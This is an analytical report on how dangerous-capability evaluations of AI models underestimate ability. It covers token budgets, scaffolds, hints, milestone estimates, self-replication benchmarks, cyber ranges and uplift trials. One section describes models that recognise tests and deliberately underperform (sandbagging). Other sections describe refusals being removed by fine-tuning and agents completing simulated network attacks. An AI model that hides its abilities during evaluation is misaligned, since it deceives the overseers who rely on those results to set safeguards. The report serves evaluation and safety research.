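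But if the examples were often wrong, the model stayed below its best score no matter how many it saw. It also fell well short at explaining mistakes in code, even with good examples. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may face both problems, because experts can't easily demonstrate tasks that nobody should carry out, and no one can demonstrate tasks beyond human ability. The experiment also doesn't show how much new tools or a very large fine-tuning run would add, since these may give a model abilities it lacked.

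*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports successes in unlocking password-locked models with fine-tuning, but warns that models that hold back for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock. With ten test models and one team of auditors, it could not estimate how often such methods succeed, so evaluators can't yet use its results to decide how many points to add to a score.

### From a $36 budget to a seven-figure one

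The size of the gap also depends on the attacker's budget. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested a small budget of eight hours of computation on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. Its agent, built on an open-weight model, started with a 58% success rate on exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. The extra computation raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Some of the gain came from allowing several attempts, and the gain was smaller where an attacker would have only one chance.

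Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI considered a much richer attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget, which was too small to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

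In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. It scored about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests, and did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Some of its improvement over the released model came from removing refusals. The released model had scored zero on one test because it declined to answer, so that score did not measure its capability.

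This experiment let OpenAI argue that gpt-oss was safe without stating how far it was from the company's High threshold, the point at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold. If gpt-oss was no better than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was below the threshold too. The argument therefore depends on the judgement about o3. The margin may have been thin, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

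Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, since publishing another model adds less danger if similar ones are already available. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little danger in biology. They did not fine-tune the rivals in the same way, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with them.

### Scores that rise with the token budget

The largest recent gains come from letting a model work longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in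 one version the researchers told it whether each was correct. They also reanalysed cyber results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where they work.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million increased scores on the software benchmarks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. The simulated 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, required at least 30 million tokens, so the institute would not have seen Mythos Preview finish it with a limit of 10 million.

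AISI also calculated the length of cyber task that the leading models can complete with an 80% success rate. It was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from the larger budget equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress. If a developer had tested with 2.5 million tokens and left a six-month buffer, the gap due to elicitation alone would have been more than twice the buffer.

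AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. The institute gives a hypothetical case in which a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If 30% is the danger line and attackers can use 50 million tokens, a developer that tests with 2 million has to set the trigger at 5%. A few lucky or unlucky runs could decide the result at that level, so the developer would do better to run the longer test.

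Results outside cybersecurity are more mixed. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on mostly software tasks. This fits AISI's software results if most of the gain comes below 8 million tokens. METR also replaced its own simple agent programs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial ones, which did no better. In Wallace and colleagues' biology tests, having several copies of the model vote on the answer didn't help.

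In medicine, the performance of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, found no gain from higher reasoning effort or from combining three runs. More computation can even lower accuracy: in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two smaller open-weight models were most accurate on competition maths at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that.

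AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If that is right, a cyber evaluation needs a much larger allowance for computation than a set of biology questions does. But the difference could shrink if people also give models a way to check their biology answers.

### What the set-up alone can hide

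A developer can also miss a large part of a model's ability for reasons other than a lack of money. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles give a current measure of how much can be missed. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores with those of two earlier models, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

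| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public puzzles) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | at least 29.7 |

With the standard set-up, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only a record of moves and its own notes. The adapted set-up preserves the reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI does both in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The low scores therefore came from testing the model without features that ordinary customers get. A developer that made this mistake in a dangerous-capability test would underestimate what even customers with no special skill could do with the model.

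GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run scored higher than its best standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The gap in scores also depends on other settings, such as reasoning effort. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapted one, a gap of about 80 points instead of 37.

The measured gap shrinks from 37 points for GPT-6 to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra only because scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra might also have solved harder puzzles. To measure an elicitation gap, evaluators need a test on which the model can't score 100% even with their best set-up.

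ARC Prize now reports both scores, because a uniform set-up makes it easier to compare companies' models. AISI similarly limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks time horizons, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Such a limit makes sense for following a trend, but a developer that uses the trend to set its trigger has to add back the ability the limit hides.

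### How much effort is enough

A common standard is that evaluators should try at least as hard as a motivated attacker would. Anthropic's 2023 allowance of 1% of training cost would have been about $500,000 for GPT-4, if Davidson and colleagues were right that its training compute cost around $50 million. That is nearly 14,000 times what Wei and colleagues spent, and somewhat less than the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker.

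An evaluator needs to do more than match an attacker's total budget, because an attacker can spend all of it on one target. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average cyber run cost about $10. At that price, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each spends $10,000, but only $100 on each task. An attacker with $10,000 and a single goal could pay for 1,000 attempts at it. Once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of people can also work on the model at the same time and share what they find.

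Evaluators also have to allow for falling prices. If the cost of running a model drops to a quarter within a year or two, the same money buys two more doublings of the token budget, which add about 11 points in AISI's hypothetical case. A developer that wants its result to hold for that long therefore has to spend more than today's attackers would. It has some advantages over attackers, such as full access to the weights and, at the large companies, better training methods than most attackers can use.

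Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score may level off because of a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long records. A plateau also holds only for the kind of effort testers increased. The scores of the GPT-4 agents in METR's 2024 experiment levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but some cyber agents now improve with a hundred times as many. On ARC-AGI-3, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's standard score only to 62.7%, although changing two settings would have raised it to nearly 100%.

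Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on its cyber tests, proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget per attempt is small, because few attempts succeed, and it rises again when the budget is large, because the model keeps working on attempts it has already ruined. For catastrophic risks, evaluators should go past the budget with the lowest cost per success, because an attacker who badly wants to succeed would spend more for a better chance. For example, if ten attempts at $10 each produce one success and ten at $40 each produce two, such an attacker would choose the $40 attempts, even though each success costs $200 instead of $100.

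Whether testers should tell the model that an answer is correct depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows when it has worked, so it is realistic to let a model try again until it succeeds. A person following bad biological advice may not find out until much later, if at all. In that case, a score that counts one correct answer among hundreds as success would overstate the gap.

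### Whether the gap carries over to the next model

These experiments are expensive, so a developer would like to measure the gap once and apply it to later models. Some of AISI's figures suggest this might work over short periods. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of six. At the current frontier, the horizon rises from 2 hours to an estimated 14, a factor of about seven. Multiplying the frontier's 2 hours by the earlier factor would have predicted 12 hours, which is close to the estimate. Adding the earlier difference of 3 hours and 20 minutes would have predicted only about 5 hours and 20 minutes.

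Two estimates are little evidence, though, and AISI found that older models gained less from the extra tokens. Among models from the past year, its trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that always tests at the smaller budget will therefore underestimate both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving, and would need to enlarge its safety buffer with each new model.

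Tools carry over from one model to another less reliably. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models running inside different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. One scaffold helped every model on a benchmark of scientific programming, but on a benchmark for AI assistants, switching scaffolds made some models more accurate and others less. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with the simpler of its two scaffolds and GPT-5 with the more complex one. Evaluators who reuse one model's best scaffold on the next may therefore get a score that is too low.

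Changes in training can matter even more. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained small models on maths problems with a fixed limit on answer length. After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, one model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both were tested at that length, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000 tokens, because it had learned to give short answers and rarely used the extra room. A developer that knew only the scores at 4,000 tokens would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

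The safest course is to test each new model with both a small and a large budget. AISI is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, which would make this more practical. Until that works, a developer that can't repeat the full experiment could use the largest gap it has seen between small- and large-budget results in recent models, plus an allowance for growth. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the gain from the best techniques changes over the years and using that rate to design buffers. Eli and Joel made an early attempt to forecast these gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that it involved a lot of guesswork.

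### Models that recognise a test or hold back

All these methods assume that a model does its best when given the right tools and enough time, which isn't true of a model that deliberately underperforms. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but always stops at 30%, testers will see that more tokens and better tools don't raise its score. They may conclude that they have reached the model's limit and add nothing to the buffer, when the true gap is 30 percentage points.

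A model can hold back only during tests if it recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes results from AISI, which asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who had only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

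Other counts of how often models spontaneously mention being tested vary widely. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its tests, but treats it as a lower bound because models may notice a test without mentioning it.

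None of these figures measures how often models deliberately underperform in dangerous-capability tests, and recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. When Knecht and colleagues added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, the models' answers changed little, if at all. Schoen and colleagues made similar changes, which did alter how often models acted covertly. The evidence therefore doesn't support subtracting a fixed number of points for test recognition.

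*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A capability evaluator in that position could still report what the model did, but would have no sound basis for an upper limit on what it can do.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models identify a particular benchmark as a test, so that evaluators can find and replace the most obvious ones. Fine-tuning on good examples may recover a hidden ability, as it did with password-locked models. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method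 requires access to the model's internals.

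## Experiments that simplify the task or help the model

Evaluators can also treat a model's success at an easier version of the dangerous task as a warning. They can make the task easy enough for weaker models, or keep the full task and give the model hints or a ready-made plan. The buffer is the progress models still have to make before they can do the real task without help. Barnes told AXRP that such buffers might be easier to build than ones based on scaling curves.

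Suppose no model has ever completed a certain ten-step task alone. A developer writes out a plan for the task, and its newest model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts with the plan and in none without it. Testing with the plan lets the developer see progress while every model still scores zero on the task alone. But the developer still has to find out how long later models will take to succeed without the plan.

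### Parts of a task in place of the whole

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the abilities a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without permission. The tasks fall into 20 groups and cover four parts of the process: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only 9 groups. AISI judged that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat, since they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

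These scores can't be used to calculate how often a model would complete the whole process. If every part is necessary, a model that passes 19 of the 20 groups and always fails the other can't replicate itself. Its 95% score would look close to the danger line, but the real distance depends on how soon models learn the missing skill.

AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks each test a single skill in a self-contained setting, while its cyber ranges, such as a simulated 32-step network attack, require a model to combine many skills. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level narrow task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time and became the first model to complete the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

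A developer that had set its trigger at the first success on an expert-level task would have had about 12 months' warning before a model completed the range. If it had waited until a model got halfway through the range, it would have had much less, because Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, came out two months before Mythos Preview. Each figure comes from a single case, but the choice of easier version clearly has a large effect on how much warning a developer gets.

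The score on narrow tasks did not reliably predict the chance of completing the range. If all 32 steps were as hard as an expert-level task and allowed only one try each, a model with a 73% success rate would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview did far better than that, presumably because most of the steps are easier and it could retry the ones it failed.

Later narrow-task results instead overstated how reliably models could complete a full attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that on every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. But a newer version of the model completed the 32-step range in only 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but completed the 32-step range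 in only 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a perfect score on narrow tasks how often a model would complete a full attack.

Counting the steps a model completes inside the range works better. If every step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the attempt, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. It finished none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a 46% chance of finishing, and it finished three of ten. Both models finished less often than predicted, though ten attempts each are too few to rule out chance. If the pattern is real, the later steps are harder, and the average overstates how close a model is to finishing.

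In a test with many steps, failing an early one can also hide whether a model could do the later ones. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial part. To find out, evaluators would have to start the model at that part.

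### Practice networks without defenders

AISI's ranges are also easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. A developer could treat success on such a range as a warning and count the missing defences as its buffer.

The size of that buffer depends on how good the defences are. Suppose a model completes an undefended 32-step attack 60% of the time. It would succeed in about 43% of attempts if defenders had a 1% chance of catching it at each step, and in about 12% if they had a 5% chance. A model might also learn to avoid detection, and AISI can't measure that ability on a network without defenders.

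For some targets there is no buffer. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. For an attacker who chooses such targets, the simplified test is close to the real task, so a developer worried about these attacks should treat success on the range as crossing the capability threshold. AISI is now building ranges with active defences. It could measure this buffer for the first time by running the same model with and without those defences.

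### General abilities as precursors

Microsoft's trigger is much further from any particular danger. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats six general abilities as precursors of high-risk ones. These six include scientific and mathematical reasoning, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft uses a benchmark to test for these abilities only if the best models typically score below 70%, if it measures an advanced ability rather than a specific application, and if it has enough questions to average out chance variation.

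These rules keep the tests difficult, but they don't establish how far a model with a given score is from being able to help with a weapon. Microsoft also has to replace a benchmark once the best models do well on it, which makes it harder to measure how long a dangerous ability takes to appear after a model reaches a given score. Barnes wanted researchers to check how closely scores on tasks designed for one threat match scores on tasks designed for another. If they match very closely, the tests mostly measure general competence, and a developer using them would get the same warning for every threat at once.

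### Cybench: breaking the task into steps for the model

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model benefits when evaluators break a task into steps. Its 40 tasks come from professional-level hacking competitions, in which teams exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

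In unguided mode, the model received only the goal. In guided mode, it answered a series of questions, such as which file contained the weakness, and the last one asked for the hidden text. The hint gap here is the guided success rate minus the unguided one. The table gives the results for one attempt per task and the share of all questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Hint gap in points | Questions answered |
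|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | −2.5 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | +5.0 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | +2.5 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | −2.5 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | −2.5 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | +2.5 | 8.2% |

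Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the gaps range from one task lost to three gained. Across all eight models, guidance raised successes from 31 to 35 out of 320. Three models did slightly worse with guidance, possibly because of limits on the number of actions they could take. A model could take 15 actions on an unguided task but only 5 on each guided question, including the last and hardest one.

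The questions showed a model where to look, but models often failed for other reasons. No model solved the hardest task, even after the questions had pointed to the right kind of attack. Partial success didn't predict full success well. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions correctly but solved only 10% of the tasks in each mode.

The gap also depended on the model's tools. Zhang and colleagues gave their two best models a more flexible way to use the command line and counted the best of three attempts. Guidance then raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20% to 27.5% and GPT-4o's from 10% to 20%. With guidance and the new tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task that had taken the fastest human team two hours, whereas no model without guidance solved one that had taken more than 11 minutes.

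Later models soon did better alone than these models had done with guidance. The highest guided score in the Cybench paper was 27.5%. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmark scores related to AI takeover, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 35% and Claude Opus 4 at 38% in May 2025, nine months after the paper came out. Another model may have passed 27.5% sooner. The comparison is rough because the testers used different set-ups and the totals don't show whether the later models solved the same tasks.

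Progress then sped up. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025. A separate page, *Cybench*, summarises Anthropic's results on 35 of the tasks and lists Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 89% and Opus 4.6 at 100%. The score rose by 34 points in the eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. At that pace, models would close Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.5-point gap in about two weeks.

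### OpenAI's test with hints and with code

OpenAI varied the amount of help more widely when it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It built two simulated networks, one resembling a small online shop's and a simpler one with two machines. In the normal version of the test, the model got the goal and a way into the network. A second version added a rough plan, and a third gave the model code for part of the solution.

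No model completed either scenario unaided or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy, and the older models o1 and o3-mini could complete the simpler one. The plan helped o3 and o4-mini get further because it identified which parts of the network mattered and in what order. But in the shop scenario they got stuck when they had to break into a server, and they got past that step only with the code.

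OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a high risk of carrying out cyber operations on their own, but its test could not rule out occasional success. It ran the shop scenario 30 times for each level of help, and 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI also used different scoring rules for different amounts of help. A model working alone or with the plan passed if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, while a model with the code had only one attempt. Without the code, the models failed even under the more generous rule, so the gap would be at least as large if OpenAI had scored every version the same way.

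Three months later, OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT Agent. In the simpler scenario, it did slightly better alone than o3 but worse than o4-mini. When given the plan, it made more progress but still could not complete the task. The gap between succeeding with the code and succeeding alone therefore lasted more than three months. It may not have lasted much more than a year, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range without help in April 2026. This is only a rough guide, because the two organisations' networks are different.

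### Estimating rare success from its parts

The hint gap doesn't measure how likely a model is to succeed alone. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to estimate this for tasks on which a model almost never succeeds.

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the model must complete in order. Evaluators start the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. They multiply these success rates to estimate the model's chance of completing the whole task. If a model completes the first step in 8 of 10 attempts, the second in 5 of 10 and the third in 2 of 10, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%.

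Testing each step of a task separately is most useful when success is rare. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model completes each 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.25%. If evaluators run the whole task 100 times, there is a 78% chance they see no successes. If they run each step 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, and the typical error in the overall estimate falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.16. A developer can therefore track a model's chance of success as it rises towards 1%, when tests of the whole task would mostly show zeros.

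When a model can't complete a step at all, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. Each time the model has to act, it proposes N different actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action likely to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model has received.

Phuong and colleagues measure this help in bits, where each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the top action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.58 and the third as 3.58. If an expert picks positions 1, 3, 1 and 2 over four steps, the total is 1 + 3.58 + 1 + 2.58, or about 8.2 bits. The model's estimated chance of succeeding alone is then 1/(2 × 12 × 2 × 6), or 1 in 288.

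A developer could state a safety buffer in bits of help, for example by issuing a warning when a model needs fewer than 10 bits. That works only if the number of bits matches the model's real chance of success.

### Testing the estimates against true success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that models could already complete some of the time. GPT-4o did most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the rest. The researchers ran each full task 100 times to find the true success rate, counting any run that ended with the right answer as a success. They also ran each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, the model proposed 16 actions at every step.

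| Task | True success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculating gas volumes | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Number-sequence programs | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
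| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Marathon-pace calculation | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 percentage points. On seven, the true rate was above the upper end of the method's range. The error can use up much of a safety buffer. If each doubling of compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success, the difference between 55.6% and 91% on the gas task is equivalent to a 4.3-fold increase in compute.

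The estimates were off mainly because models reached the right answer by other routes. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the estimates were close to the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. On the scavenger hunt, 79% of runs ended with the right answer, but only 46% met this stricter standard. The researchers chose tasks with a natural order, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as fixing a large program, where a model can start in several places.

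The starting point of each step also affects the estimate. On the program-modifying task, few runs passed the first step, and those that did left poor work for the next step to build on. This helps explain why the milestone estimate was too low even by the strict standard. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, although only 1% of complete runs met the strict standard. Evaluators who prepare a good starting point can therefore overestimate a model's ability.

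Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were also too low on every task, usually by a factor of more than ten, and had little relation to the true rates. The formula counts at least one bit per step, even if almost any action would work. In the doubling task, the model submits a number eight times, so the total is 8 bits even if the expert picks the top action every time. That gives an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%, while the true rate was 96%.

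Because every step adds at least one bit, no conversion table from bits to probabilities can fix the method. Evaluators could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, until its total matched that of a hard one. A trigger of 10 bits would then mean different things for different tasks, and a task with more than ten steps could never get down to it.

The expert could instead count how many of the proposed actions would make progress and use that share as the success rate for the step. The same researchers tried this and got estimates much closer to the true rates, including 98% for the doubling task. But for the gas task they got 24%, when the true rate was 91%. The method also assumes a model can never recover from a bad choice, which becomes less realistic as models get better at correcting their mistakes.

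Both of Phuong and colleagues' methods therefore underestimate a model's capabilities, so a developer that relies on them will warn of danger too late.

### What forty failures can rule out

Phuong and colleagues reported that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. They calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was probably below 1 in 2,700.

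However, an attacker may make many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts at individual steps a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. With 97.5% confidence, the forty failures rule out a chance above 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only up to 10 if the model keeps the steps it has already completed.

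The difference comes from whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. A model that completes each step 8.8% of the time could still plausibly fail forty times in a row. At that rate, its chance of completing four steps in a row is about 1 in 17,000. But if it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them within ten attempts is close to 1%. Many real attackers can keep their progress. Someone who has stolen a password, for example, still has it after the next step fails.

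Stronger assurance can require more testing than is feasible. To show that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task within a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if the model always starts over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the model has no other route to the goal, doesn't improve with practice and doesn't reach an easier position by itself than the one evaluators prepared. They further assume that success at different steps has no common cause. Suppose a model completes both steps of a task when its user has supplied a certain tool, and neither without it, and that users supply the tool 10% of the time. Evaluators who measure each step separately get 10% for each and multiply the two rates to get 1%, but the true success rate for the whole task is 10%.

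### When a hint gap can serve as a buffer

A hint gap is useful as a buffer only if the help removes something that is holding the model back, and on Cybench the help mostly didn't. The largest gap in single attempts was Llama 3.1 405B's rise from 7.5% to 15%. If each doubling of compute adds 1 to the log-odds of success, that rise is equivalent to using 1.7 times as much compute. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, this gives about three months' warning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without hints, the gap gave no warning.

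Evaluators can also give too much help. OpenAI's code got models past the point where they were stuck, but it may also have removed most of the difficulty. A developer that treated success with the code as a warning sign would have issued warnings about o1 and o3-mini, which were far from completing even the simpler scenario alone. It would be better to test several levels of help and record when models first succeed at each. OpenAI tested three versions, but the step from a rough plan to partial code was large enough that a developer would want levels in between.

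Breaking a task into steps can hide how hard it is to plan. If evaluators choose the steps, the model doesn't have to work out what to do next, recognise a dead end or keep track of what it has learned over many hours. A model may then do every step reliably but fail at the whole task because it can't put the steps together. Even if the gap between the two looks large and stable, a single improvement in planning could close it. AISI's results with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest that some models are now close to this point in cybersecurity. Evaluators can check for it by giving a model the plan, having it carry out the whole task in one run, and comparing the result with its scores on the separate steps.

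The developer also has to convert the gap into compute or time. In the example at the start of this section, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with a plan and in none of 20 without it. Twenty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. If the true rate with the plan is 60%, and we again assume that each doubling of compute adds 1 to the log-odds, the model needs at least 2.2 more doublings to do as well alone. That is 4.7 times the compute, or about eight months at ninefold growth and four at 81-fold growth. These are lower limits, since the true unaided rate may be far below 14%, but they depend on an assumed slope that would not hold if planning improved suddenly.

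Tracking how long real models take to improve avoids the need for a slope. Suppose a developer has five harmless tasks similar to the dangerous one, and models took 3, 7, 8, 11 and 16 months to go from first succeeding with a plan to first succeeding alone. The average is nine months, but a developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards would have been too late on one task in five. It should plan for the shortest time or raise the alarm when models succeed with a level of help that weaker models can already use. Barnes suggested building families of tasks in which each task relates to its parts in the same way as those parts relate to their own smaller parts. If the relation holds, a developer can measure how long models take to get from the smallest parts to the middle level and use that to predict how long they will take to reach the whole task.

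Even a well-measured hint gap provides a safety buffer only if no one in the threat scenario can supply the hints. If the danger is a model acting alone, success with hints comes before the capability threshold. But a skilled hacker working with a model can supply similar help by writing the plan and some of the code. In that case, a model that succeeds with hints is already dangerous, so the developer has to set the trigger at an even easier version of the task.

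## Trials with people and checks against real work

A capability threshold for misuse describes what people can do with a model, but the tests covered so far measure what a model can do. Uplift trials come closer than any other test to measuring what the threshold describes. Researchers give one group a model and ordinary tools such as search engines, give a second group only the ordinary tools, and set both groups the same task. If they assign people at random, differences in talent and experience should roughly cancel out, so any difference in results too large to be chance comes from the model.

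In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express the result as the ratio of the AI-assisted group's performance to the unassisted group's. They also want researchers to test the model alone, because the assisted group may simply be copying its answers. Few companies had run such a trial by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other companies.

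### Written plans

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic describes the trial as controlled but does not mention random assignment.

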